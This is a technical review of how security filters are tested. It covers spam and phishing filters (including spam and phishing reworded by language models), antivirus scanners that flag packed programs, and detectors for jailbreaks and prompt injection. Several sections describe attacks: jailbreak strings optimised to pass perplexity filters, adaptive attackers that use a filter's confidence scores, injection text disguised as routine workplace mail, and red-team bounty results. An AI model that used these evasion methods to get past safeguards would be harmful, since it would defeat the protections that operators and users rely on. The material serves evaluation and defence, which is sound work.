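Sending test messages is more worthwhile for an attacker when the filter protects more people. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable if it got 10 million messages through. For a filter that protects 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests might be too many.

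On unaltered mail, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter at the same false-positive rate. But it gave some words very large weights, so an attacker who could find those words needed far fewer of them to defeat it. A static test would have led an operator to choose the filter that was easier to defeat. Both filters wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail, although some of that was due to users' labelling mistakes. When the researchers briefly tried a rate of 5%, the filters were more vulnerable.

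Lowd and Meek tested whether retraining would restore detection. They added up to 100 words to each spam message from a list of 1,000 that they had found by testing. The amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked fell by 63% or 87%, depending on the list, and the amount that maximum entropy blocked fell by more than 99%. They then added altered messages to the training data, gave them extra weight and retrained the filters. Both filters blocked almost exactly as much altered spam as they had original spam, with a loss of at most 0.15%.

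Those results favour the defender, because the attacker kept using the same word list after retraining. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Retraining barely helped when Wittel and Wu added only the original spam message (see the table of SpamBayes results). The filter apparently needed examples of the altered messages.

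Attackers can also exploit retraining. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train a filter. The filter began to treat those words as suspicious, and its precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. A later study found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless. Justin Mason, who worked on the 2004 experiment, replied in a 2008 mailing-list thread called *interesting paper* that he had not seen spammers use such attacks.

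Graham-Cumming's explanation for this kind of restraint, at least for the attacks he reviewed, was that they were real but "either impractical or defeatable". In one of his experiments, he had to send a filter 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered, about 3,400 for each one delivered. Attacks that rely on testing fail if the spammer cannot learn which messages arrived, and an operator can cut off much of that information by blocking remote images and delivery reports. In the laboratory, by contrast, the attacker has perfect feedback, a filter that does not change and no other filters to get past.

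### Spam reworded by a language model

A language model makes it easier to change a message because it can rewrite the whole text at once. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (2024), Josten and Weis tested SpamAssassin in its default configuration. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword old spam that the filter had caught, then ran the reworded messages through the filter. It missed 73.7% of them when the researchers removed most of the headers, but only 9.4% when they kept the original headers.

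The lower figure is probably closer to what a spammer would achieve, since real mail arrives with headers. The higher figure also comes from an unusual sample. With most of the headers removed, SpamAssassin missed 91% of the spam before anyone reworded it. That left few messages to attack, and the higher figure rests on 101 misses out of 137. Josten and Weis also report a combined miss rate of 95.8%, but most of those misses were messages the filter had missed before rewording.

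Rewording cost about 0.17 cents per message, and a spammer can send each message to thousands of people. Replacing suspicious words with milder ones was much less effective, succeeding at most 0.4% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about a fifth of the requests, while GPT-4o, a newer model, refused nearly 95%, so a spammer at the time would have preferred the older model. The researchers used a mathematical measure of similarity to check that the messages kept their meaning, but did not test whether people would still respond to them. They also caution that their spam was almost 20 years old, which may have affected the results.

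In *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), Afane, Wei and colleagues tested the commercial filters of Gmail and Proofpoint, along with SpamAssassin, on 600 phishing emails and 600 legitimate ones. They then had a language model reword the phishing emails in two ways. The more effective rewording lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 88.0% for Gmail, from 95.8% to 86.5% for SpamAssassin and from 96.2% to 88.6% for Proofpoint. The legitimate half of the emails did not change, so these declines understate the effect: each filter missed roughly 90 to 110 more of the 600 phishing emails. In a second collection, of advance-fee frauds, accuracy fell less, by 3 to 7 points.

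Afane and colleagues also retrained three simple classifiers on a collection that included reworded phishing. Accuracy on reworded emails rose by 10 to 13 percentage points, with the best classifier reaching 94.4%. But the test emails were all phishing, so a classifier could have scored higher just by flagging more emails of every kind, and the test could not detect any increase in false positives.

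Later work suggests that no single way of rewording a message defeats all filters. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detectors, without retraining them, on public collections of phishing and legitimate text. Nine did worse on text written by language models than on text written by people. The best detector's score fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Some of the decline may reflect other differences between the collections. But detection still varied widely when Chen and colleagues kept the instructions the same and changed only the model that wrote the phishing. One detector caught 7.4% of the messages from a DeepSeek model, and another caught 87.8%.

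Chen and colleagues also found that a feature can become less useful because benign content changes. Persuasive techniques such as appeals to authority were more common in phishing than in legitimate messages when people wrote the text, but most of that difference disappeared when language models wrote it. The models made phishing more persuasive, but they usually made harmless messages more persuasive by a larger margin. A filter that treats persuasion as a warning sign could therefore become less accurate as ordinary people start to write with language models, even if no attacker adapts.

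*Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) ran 386 phishing emails through a current version of SpamAssassin with that year's rules. Emails with malformed web formatting tended to get higher spam scores, which suggests that old rules against sloppy construction still catch some recent phishing.

### Harmless programs that scanners flag

Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse by packing harmless programs. Packing doesn't change what a program does, so if a scanner flags a harmless program only after it is packed, the packing caused the alarm.

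In 2013, Lakshman Nataraj and others at the University of California, Santa Barbara, submitted almost 8,000 Windows system files to VirusTotal, both as they were and after packing them with four packers. A participant wrote in Dark Reading that no engine had flagged the originals. There were 16,663 packed files, and *When Malware Is Packing Heat* (Balzarotti and Vigna, 2018) lists the share that ten or more engines flagged for each packer: 0% for UPX, 72.78% for BEP, 98.72% for NsPack and 99.88% for Upack.

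Vendors' blacklists of particular packers may explain much of that range. *Exepacker blacklisting* (2007), an article in the trade journal Virus Bulletin, gives the reasons of one vendor, VirusBuster. The company considered packing a good sign of malware, felt unable to ignore it, and noted that other vendors were already blacklisting packers. Its support staff looked for packed files in the Windows system folders of computers that might be infected, and the files they found were almost always malware. This rule is much narrower than a general blacklist because it applies only to suspect computers, and only to folders where packed files are unusual. UPX was probably a poor candidate for blacklisting because many legitimate developers use it.

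Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the test on 613 programs from a new installation of Windows 10, using the commercial packer Themida. More than ten engines flagged 564 of them, or 92%. These figures establish that the engines were reacting to the packer, but they are not the false-positive rates an ordinary user would experience, because few people would pack Windows' own files.

In February 2019, the same researchers tested six engines that, according to their makers, applied machine learning to a file's contents without running it. For each of ten packers, they submitted 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious programs. The engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the benign programs and flagged the malicious ones at almost the same rates. The likelihood ratio was between 0.97 and 1.03 for every combination of engine and packer, so an alarm on a packed file gave almost no indication of whether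 it was malicious.

Two details suggest that the engines had learned a general rule against packing. They flagged 67% to 86% of the benign programs packed with UPX, which had caused no trouble in a 2013 study, although that study counted only files that ten engines agreed on. They also flagged 69% to 86% of those packed with a tool the researchers had written themselves, which could not have been on any blacklist. Vendors may have corrected this since 2019. VirusTotal discourages using its service to compare products, but Aghakhani and colleagues say they wanted to see how engines treat packed files in general, not to rank them.

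### What classifiers learn from packed files

To find out how such a rule arises, Aghakhani and colleagues built their own classifiers. They assembled 50,724 programs found in the wild, drawn from a security vendor and an existing research collection. All 33,681 malicious programs were packed, as were 12,647 of the 17,043 benign ones. Packing was also common among both malicious and benign programs in the vendor's own records. The researchers then packed the programs again with nine widely used packers and their own tool, which produced 341,444 more files, for a total of 392,168. They described each file by 56,543 features, such as short byte sequences, section sizes and readable strings.

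A classifier trained on packed malware and unpacked benign programs wrongly flagged 2.6% of new unpacked benign programs and 23.4% of new packed ones. In another experiment, the benign training files were packed with one group of packers and the malicious ones with the rest, and the groups were then swapped for testing. Accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%, far below the 50% that guessing would achieve. The classifier had learned to recognise the packers and used them to decide nearly every case.

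In an earlier study, Balzarotti and Vigna showed how an ordinary test can hide a classifier's errors on packed benign programs. They gradually replaced the unpacked malware in a training set with packed malware and kept the benign programs unpacked. The share of packed benign programs that the classifier wrongly flagged rose from 7.0% to 52.5%. Its measured accuracy also rose, from 94.6% to 96.8%, because packing made the malware and benign programs in the test easier to separate.

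The remedy is to include packed benign programs in the training data. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained their classifier without any, it wrongly flagged 99.76% of benign files packed with the nine common packers. When all the benign training files were packed, the rate fell to 16.03%. As in Mohammed and Zhang's experiment, the classifier could no longer rely on a shortcut, in this case packing, and had to use other features.

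Packers leave parts of a program unchanged. Many keep the headers of embedded files, the version information or a record of the compiler used. Some of these remnants are more common in benign programs. For example, headers of a Microsoft archive format appeared in 6,717 benign files in the wild collection and 1,269 malicious ones. Such a remnant can improve a classifier's score, but it need not be related to what the program does.

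In the wild collection, a classifier whose benign training examples were all packed wrongly flagged 16.24% of unpacked benign programs, compared with 3.18% for a classifier whose benign examples were all unpacked. The training set therefore has to contain both packed and unpacked benign programs.

### Unfamiliar packers

The remedy can fail when a packer removes information that the classifier relies on. Aghakhani and colleagues tested a classifier on each of the nine packers after training it on the other eight. It wrongly flagged 43.65% of benign programs packed with tElock, 47.49% with PECompact and 83.06% with kkrunchy. For the other six packers, the rate was between 5% and 17%. The classifier had relied on version information, which kkrunchy strips out. It missed less than 5% of the malware in each of the nine tests, so its errors with unfamiliar commercial packers were mostly false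 alarms.

When tested on packed programs from the wild, a classifier trained on programs from all nine packers missed about 42% of the malware and wrongly flagged 7.27% of the benign programs. Malware authors often write their own packers, which apparently left traces different from those in the training data. Such packers can produce low-entropy malware like the samples Mantovani and colleagues studied. Operators therefore can't assume that a classifier will err toward flagging programs whose packing is unfamiliar.

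The researchers' own tool encrypted the entire program, leaving a classifier almost nothing to use. Accuracy was still 72.67%, but only because the benign programs in the collection tended to be larger, which affected the size and entropy of the encrypted files. Without those two features, and with features chosen from a balanced set of files, accuracy dropped to 50%. A filter that does not run the program then has to treat all such files alike, so it either blocks honest developers' programs or lets in the malware.

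Even careful training did not protect against an attacker who knew the classifier. The researchers trained a classifier on a balanced mixture, and it had a false-positive rate of 9.70% and a false-negative rate of 5.33%. They then took the 2,494 malicious programs it had caught and added fragments that were more common in benign files, without changing what the programs did. With an average of 34 additions, 2,483 of the programs evaded the classifier. This is nearly the worst case for a defender, since the researchers, acting as attackers, had built the classifier, had its training data and faced no other defence.

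A similar weakness turned up in a commercial product in 2019. Aghakhani and colleagues report that another group of researchers got known malware, including the WannaCry ransomware, past Cylance's antivirus engine by adding text from an online game. Games are often packed and obfuscated to prevent cheating and copying, so they look much like malware to a scanner. A vendor that wants to avoid blocking games has to give weight to features that identify them, and an attacker can copy those features.

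### Mislabelled files in later training data

False positives can also spread from one filter to the next. Researchers who build malware classifiers need thousands of labelled files, and many get the labels by counting how many VirusTotal engines flag each one. If the engines flag files because they are packed, benign packed programs enter the training data labelled as malware.

A researcher who labelled a file malicious whenever more than ten engines flagged it would mislabel 564 of the 613 harmless Windows programs packed with Themida. A classifier trained on those labels would probably learn to treat Themida as a sign of malware. If it flagged all 613 programs in a test that used the same labelling rule, its precision would appear to be 92%, although every alarm would be false. Other researchers might then use its verdicts as labels, and Aghakhani and colleagues warn that this can become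 an endless loop.

They tried to keep such errors out of their own collection by comparing a majority vote of seven well-regarded engines with the vendor's analysis of each program as it ran. For files from the existing research collection, they also used that collection's labels. They discarded 4,113 files on which the sources disagreed. Discarding them made the remaining labels more reliable but may have removed some of the packed benign programs that are hardest for engines to classify. If so, the error rates they measured on benign programs from the wild are too low.

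## Experiments on filters for AI prompts

Attacks on AI models suit laboratory study because researchers can automate the attacker. A program can write a prompt, send it through a filter, check the result and try again hundreds of times. Researchers can therefore run both static and adaptive tests on the same filter. The perplexity filter, which flags improbable text, was one of the first they tested both ways.

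### Why the attack text of 2023 looked improbable

The automated attack of 2023 searched for a string that made a model comply, but did not reward readable text. Very few possible strings are readable, so the result was nearly always gibberish, which has high perplexity.

Alon and Kamfonas found that every working attack string in their collection scored above 200. They compared these strings with about 175,000 benign prompts from seven sources. Some short benign prompts scored higher than the attacks, in some cases by a factor of ten. These prompts often contained code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or languages other than English.

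Alon and Kamfonas scored each cut-off on a combination of detection rate and precision that gives more weight to detection. The best cut-off for perplexity alone was about 1,000, which scored 87.2%, compared with 94.2% for their classifier that also used the prompt's length. Lowering the cut-off to 400 caught more attacks but added enough false positives to reduce the score to 83.3%.

They had run the attack with its default settings, and they expected perplexity to fall if an attacker aimed for readable text.

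### Attackers who aim for low perplexity

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested that possibility on two filters. One measured the perplexity of the whole prompt. The other divided the prompt into windows of ten tokens and flagged the prompt if any window scored too high. A short run of gibberish has little effect on the average of a long prompt but stands out in its own window. Both filters caught nearly every attack that wasn't designed to avoid them.

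The researchers then changed the attack to seek low perplexity as well as compliance. Nearly all the new prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but the windowed filter still stopped about 80% of them. When the researchers gave low perplexity more weight, the attack stopped working. Switching to readable strings therefore removed most of the attack's effect. Another version did better, passing the windowed filter 32% of the time and succeeding 52% of the time without the filter. If passing and succeeding were independent, about one attempt in six would have done both.

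Averaged over the five models that supplied the probabilities, the whole-prompt filter raised false alarms on 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter on 8.9%. (Alon and Kamfonas cite the rate as roughly 7%.) The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model, although the prompts were the same. Its likelihood ratio against adaptive attacks was about 9, so if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be true.

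Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to reject so many benign prompts and suggested passing the flagged ones to another defence. One option was to have a second model paraphrase the prompt, which usually destroyed the attack string. Paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate on the Vicuna model from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests with no attack string. It also reduced the quality of answers to benign prompts by about 10%. If the operator paraphrased only flagged prompts, about one benign user in eleven would get these worse answers.

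The attacker in these experiments could use up to 513,000 model evaluations. Jain and colleagues warned that their favourable results depended on the available search methods being weak, and that these methods might improve quickly.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, used stronger attacks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They built a cheap filter by counting how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text. If *C* is the count, the probability of a token *w*ₙ after the token before it is

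$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

with a small adjustment for pairs that never occur. The filter uses these probabilities to compute perplexity over each run of eight tokens. Boreiko and colleagues set its limit so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass.

Researchers tried five attacks on ten openly available models, using 300 harmful requests. The filter stopped the two strongest attacks almost completely until the researchers adapted them to it. After adaptation, the strongest attack had an average success rate of 82%, compared with 89% without the filter. The second strongest, a 2023 method, achieved 24%, compared with 28% without the filter. The filter only slightly reduced the success rates of attacks that had always produced readable text, but none of these averaged more than 22% even without it.

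A smaller comparison, with 50 requests to the model Llama 2, measured how much computation it took to evade two kinds of perplexity filter.

| Filter | Attack success | Median cost in arithmetic operations | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Token-pair counts | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 |
| Windowed, using Llama 2's own probabilities | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 6.8 |

Boreiko and colleagues argue that the more computationally demanding filter creates a false sense of security, since it stops no more attacks than the simpler one. But Jain and colleagues count any large increase in the computation an attacker needs as real protection. The disagreement depends partly on what the increase amounts to in practice. At its theoretical top speed, an Nvidia A100 processor would need about two minutes for the median attack without a filter and 13 minutes with the more demanding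 filter. Real attacks run more slowly, but the extra time would still deter only someone who needed a great many successful prompts.

A stricter limit gave more protection. When the filter passed only 95% of ordinary text, the strongest attack struggled to exceed 25% success on Llama 2. That limit blocked 50 times as much ordinary text as the original.

Even at the lenient setting, the filter rejected many requests in some languages. Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests and found that the filter rejected 0.3% in English, 29.0% in German, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish, but none in Chinese or Korean. Although the requests were harmful, the filter responds only to how common the token pairs are, so it would probably reject harmless text in those languages at similar rates. An operator who measured false positives only in English would not learn that the filter blocked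 most requests in Finnish.

### Benign prompts with the same perplexity

Two other tests confirm that the filter's value depends on how the attacker writes. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text and poorly against one that produced readable text. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), an attack raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 examples. The examples varied so much that any threshold would have caused many false positives or many misses.

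A benchmark can hide this problem if its benign prompts are all short, clean English. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) instead used benign prompts whose perplexities matched those of readable attacks. The test had 1,012 prompts of each kind, with attacks from five automated methods. As intended, whole-prompt perplexity did no better than chance. It ranked a random attack above a random benign prompt between 46% and 51% of the time, depending on which of six models computed it.

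The best windowed filters managed 77% to 91%, because some attacks still contained short improbable stretches. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also proposed a new detector that looks for a lasting change within the prompt. At each token, it calculates the entropy of the model's prediction for the next one, which is high when many continuations seem about equally likely. It then compares this entropy with the typical value in the operator's own fixed instructions. If *Z*ₜ is the difference at token *t*, in units of the usual variation, the detector keeps a running total

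$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Twenty tokens in a row that are each one unit above normal bring the total from 0 to 20. A single spike of five units disappears after five tokens that are one unit below normal.

This detector ranked attacks above benign prompts 82% to 91% of the time. It did better than the best windowed filter on four models, matched it on one and did worse on another. The running total seems to matter more than the choice of entropy. On Llama 2, using a running total of each token's improbability (the quantity that perplexity averages) instead raised the figure from 88% to 92%. Averaging over the whole prompt therefore lost evidence of an attack that was present in the token probabilities.

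The detector would still be a weak basis for blocking. On Llama 2, at the threshold that best balanced detection and precision, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. The test had equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, so the likelihood ratio was about 3.9. Ordinary traffic would be easier to tell from attacks than the matched benign prompts were, but none of the attacks had been adapted to the new detector, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers might learn to keep entropy steady.

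Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) proposed a related detector in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*. It measures uncertainty in the first ten tokens of a model's response. They also used fixed attacks and noted the method's limits against adaptive ones. The larger of their two test sets had 200 benign prompts. Even if the detector flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

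### Detectors that react to single words

Trained detectors for prompt injection can treat individual words as signs of attack. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) calls the resulting false alarms over-defence. In one of its examples, the detector ProtectAIv2 flagged a question about whether to ignore a warning in some code, apparently because of the word "ignore".

To measure the problem, Li and Liu looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in benign prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise removed the irrelevant ones. A language model then wrote the test set, NotInject, which consists of 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words. The table shows the share of prompts that each detector flagged in NotInject, in other benign collections and in collections of attacks.

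| Detector | NotInject | Other benign prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o, asked to act as a detector | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |

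PromptGuard, Deepset and Fmops flagged a larger share of the harmless sentences than of the attacks. Trigger words only partly explain this, because these detectors also flagged about two-thirds or more of the other benign prompts. This fits the earlier finding that deleting such words barely reduced Deepset's false refusals.

Li and Liu's main result is that accuracy on NotInject fell to around 60%, which they describe as close to random guessing. The comparison is misleading because every prompt in the set is harmless, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 100%. LlamaGuard3 scores 99.7% on NotInject but misses more than 70% of attacks.

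InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector. After training a first version, they tested it on each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token it flagged was one it had wrongly learned to associate with attacks. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens, added the sentences to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. Its false-positive rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while its detection rate rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. A standard method for discouraging shortcuts reduced false positives by about as much but lowered detection to 65.5%.

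The improvement may be smaller on real prompts, because the test resembled the training data. The same language model wrote both NotInject and the additional training sentences, with the same instructions. *CAPTURE* (2025) made a harder benign set by placing NotInject's trigger words in realistic requests from six subject areas. Li, Liu and two co-authors published a revised paper, *PIGuard* (2025), which is now also the detector's name.

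### Static and adaptive tests of twelve defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences, including PIGuard. Four were filter models, and the others relied on added instructions, extra training of the model itself or secret checks that an attacker should not be able to anticipate. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

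They tested the filters on simulated office and travel tasks, in which an AI agent reads material that contains an attacker's instructions. The static test used a standard attack text. In the adaptive test, an automated attacker made up to 800 queries per scenario and received the filter's confidence score for each one. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro first and GPT-5 Mini second. The median number of queries excludes scenarios in which the attacker never succeeded.

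| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% / 72% | 30% / 0% | 100% / 75% | 13 / 58 |
| Protect AI | 39% / 42% | 15% / 0% | 90% / 81% | 30 / 81 |
| PIGuard | 39% / 54% | 0% / 0% | 71% / 49% | 46 / 82 |
| PromptGuard | 72% / 77% | 26% / 0% | 94% / 75% | 21 / 45 |
| Model Armor | 59% / 61% | 28% / 0% | 90% / 56% | 22 / 76 |

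On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard looked perfect in the static test, but the adaptive attacker got past it in 71% of scenarios. On GPT-5 Mini, the static test could not measure the effect of any filter, because the attack text failed even without one. The adaptive attacker succeeded in 81% of scenarios with Protect AI on that model, a higher rate than with no filter, but the filter probably didn't help attackers. Nasr and colleagues left out some scenarios for Protect AI because the filter mistook the secret the attacker wanted for an attack and removed it.

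PIGuard gave the most protection but nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed. Its developers had trained it specifically to avoid false alarms, but its good results on NotInject's short sentences apparently did not carry over to the material an agent works with. PromptGuard, in a later version than the one Li and Liu tested, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate by only about two percentage points, although it also stopped few adaptive attacks. That small drop, reported by Nasr and colleagues, does not support their claim that all the filters substantially harmed the agent's usefulness.

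Many of the attackers' successful texts looked like routine workplace messages and did not openly tell the agent to ignore its user. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the detectors could not flag such texts without many more false alarms.

The result depends on generous assumptions about the attacker. Someone who hides an instruction in an email may never learn whether a filter caught it, let alone see the filter's confidence score. But anyone can download Protect AI's detector, PIGuard and PromptGuard and test attacks on them privately. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, regardless of how much computation that took. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

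### Layered filters and repeated attempts

An attacker can benefit greatly from repeated attempts without learning anything about the filter. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) measured this with 300 harmful requests and two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The static test made one attempt per request with a fixed prompt. In the adaptive test, another language model wrote up to ten prompts per request, revising them after each failure.

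One defence, the self-reminder, repeats the model's safety obligations after the user's message. Another, spotlighting, marks off the user's text and tells the model to treat it as data. The layered defence combines both with an output filter, in which the model rereads its response in a fresh context and withholds it if it seems harmful. Bayoumi and colleagues counted false refusals on 250 safe prompts from XSTest, which were written to resemble harmful requests.

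| Model and defence | Static attack success | Success within ten attempts | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen, self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen, spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama, self-reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama, spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
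| Llama, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

On Llama, the self-reminder and spotlighting performed similarly in the static test, but with ten attempts, spotlighting failed almost twice as often. An operator who relied on the static figures might have picked spotlighting for its slightly lower failure rate.

If every attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, an attacker with *n* attempts would succeed at least once with probability

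$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For the layered defence on Qwen, a 9.7% chance of success per attempt would become 64% over ten attempts if attempts were independent. The measured rate was lower, at 45.0%, probably because some requests are much harder than others and fail repeatedly. Still, a filter that stops nine attempts in ten can let through a large share of persistent attackers.

Bayoumi and colleagues checked whether the attacker also learned from the model's replies. They hid the replies for 100 of the requests to Qwen and told the attacker only that each attempt had failed. It succeeded on 41 requests against the layered defence, compared with 48 when it could read the replies and 11 in the static test. Most of the increase over the static test therefore came from the extra attempts.

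The output filter accounted for most of the layered defence's effect. On Qwen, the two input measures together reduced static success only to 18.3%, and the output filter reduced it to 9.7%. It also caused fewer of the false refusals than the input measures did, 16 of 49 on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama. An output filter checks the response, so it may still catch a harmful one when an attacker rewords the prompt. However, the filter is limited by the model's ability to recognise harm, which may be why the layered defence held up much better on Llama.

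An earlier design applied the input measures only when a classifier rated the prompt as risky. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues had proposed a similar arrangement to save computing time, using their entropy detector to select which prompts go to Llama Guard, a slower safety model. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, this avoided 17% to 22% of the calls to Llama Guard without making detection worse. Those attacks had not been adapted to the detector, however, and prompts from an attacker who learned to pass it would never reach Llama Guard.

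### What a fair adaptive test needs

Static benchmarks also overstate how well a filter works because their attacks are old or were written for other systems. Developers often train filters on published attacks, so a filter may score well because it was trained on similar ones. Attacks written for one system transfer poorly to another. When Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had defeated a defended Qwen and tried each once on Llama behind the same defence, only 7% succeeded. A benchmark made of such attacks would have made Llama look very secure.

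A fair test therefore needs an attacker who knows how the defence works and can revise the attack. The same attacker should also face the model without the filter, so that the filter gets credit only for the attacks it stops. The test should include more than one method of attack, because Jain and colleagues' attack could not keep perplexity low and still succeed, but the attacks that Boreiko and colleagues later adapted could. Nasr and colleagues also tested human attackers, in a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, the automated attacker succeeded in 69% and the participants, taken together, succeeded in all.

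Studies need to report the number of attempts with every success rate. A rate per submission can be meaningless if participants differ in skill or learn as they go. In one of the competition's challenges, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it, but the filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack.

The experiments must also identify successful attacks correctly, and most of them used a language model as the judge. Boreiko and colleagues compared several judges with human decisions on 2,000 responses. The judge they chose missed 18% of the successful attacks and wrongly counted 4% of the failures as successes. If other experiments miscounted failures at the same 4% rate, these mistakes could account for much of a measured success rate of a few per cent. An automated attacker may also learn to get responses counted as successes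 without obtaining anything harmful, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

Testing a filter on benign prompts needs as much care as testing it against attacks. Both tests should use the same threshold, because an operator can make any filter look strong against attacks by setting it to block more. The benign prompts should include ordinary traffic, to estimate how many people the filter will wrongly block, and difficult sets such as NotInject and XSTest, to show which people those are. The results for Finnish and for office tasks show how much the false-positive rate on short English prompts can differ from the rate users experience.

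Such a test can run on consumer hardware if the model is small. Bayoumi and colleagues ran theirs mainly on one consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and used a laptop to judge the responses. Attacking one request took about four minutes, and testing all eight combinations of model and defence took about 165 hours.

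## Red-team programmes and live AI releases

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has paid outside red-teamers (testers who attack a system at its owner's request) to spend thousands of hours attacking its filters. These filters are trained classifiers, built from language models, that estimate from meaning whether a request or an answer is harmful. An attacker cannot get past such a filter just by dropping one rare feature, such as encoding or gibberish, so the results show what improves when a filter relies on meaning instead of rare features.

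### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described Anthropic's first system of this kind. Its developers write a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explaining school chemistry but forbid purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers for each category, and the developers add translated, paraphrased and disguised versions. They train two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as it is generated and can stop it. The permitted examples limit false alarms, as packed benign programs do in the training data of a malware classifier.

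Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report for finding a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine contained jailbreaks that got more than six questions answered at that standard. Anthropic paid out a total of $95,000.

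Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on attacks, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the estimate may be too high because they calibrated it with participants' own reports of their hours. The usual summary, "over 3,000 hours", is the low end of the interval.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Even if it had caught every attack, its likelihood ratio would have been only about 2.3. The bounty therefore showed that a very strict filter could resist universal jailbreaks, but this one refused too much for any company to offer it to customers.

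An improved version of the prototype refused more than 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. The jailbreaks were fixed in advance, so this test did not show how the system performs against attackers who adapt. The improved version used 23.7% more computation. It also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, which was not statistically significant. This version covered only chemical weapons, but with the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

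### A week of public attacks

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of the system that was meant to block eight questions about chemical weapons. It reported the results in a web post that shares its title with the paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In the first five days, no participant got the system to answer all eight questions. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. A second jailbreak was borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer. Anthropic paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

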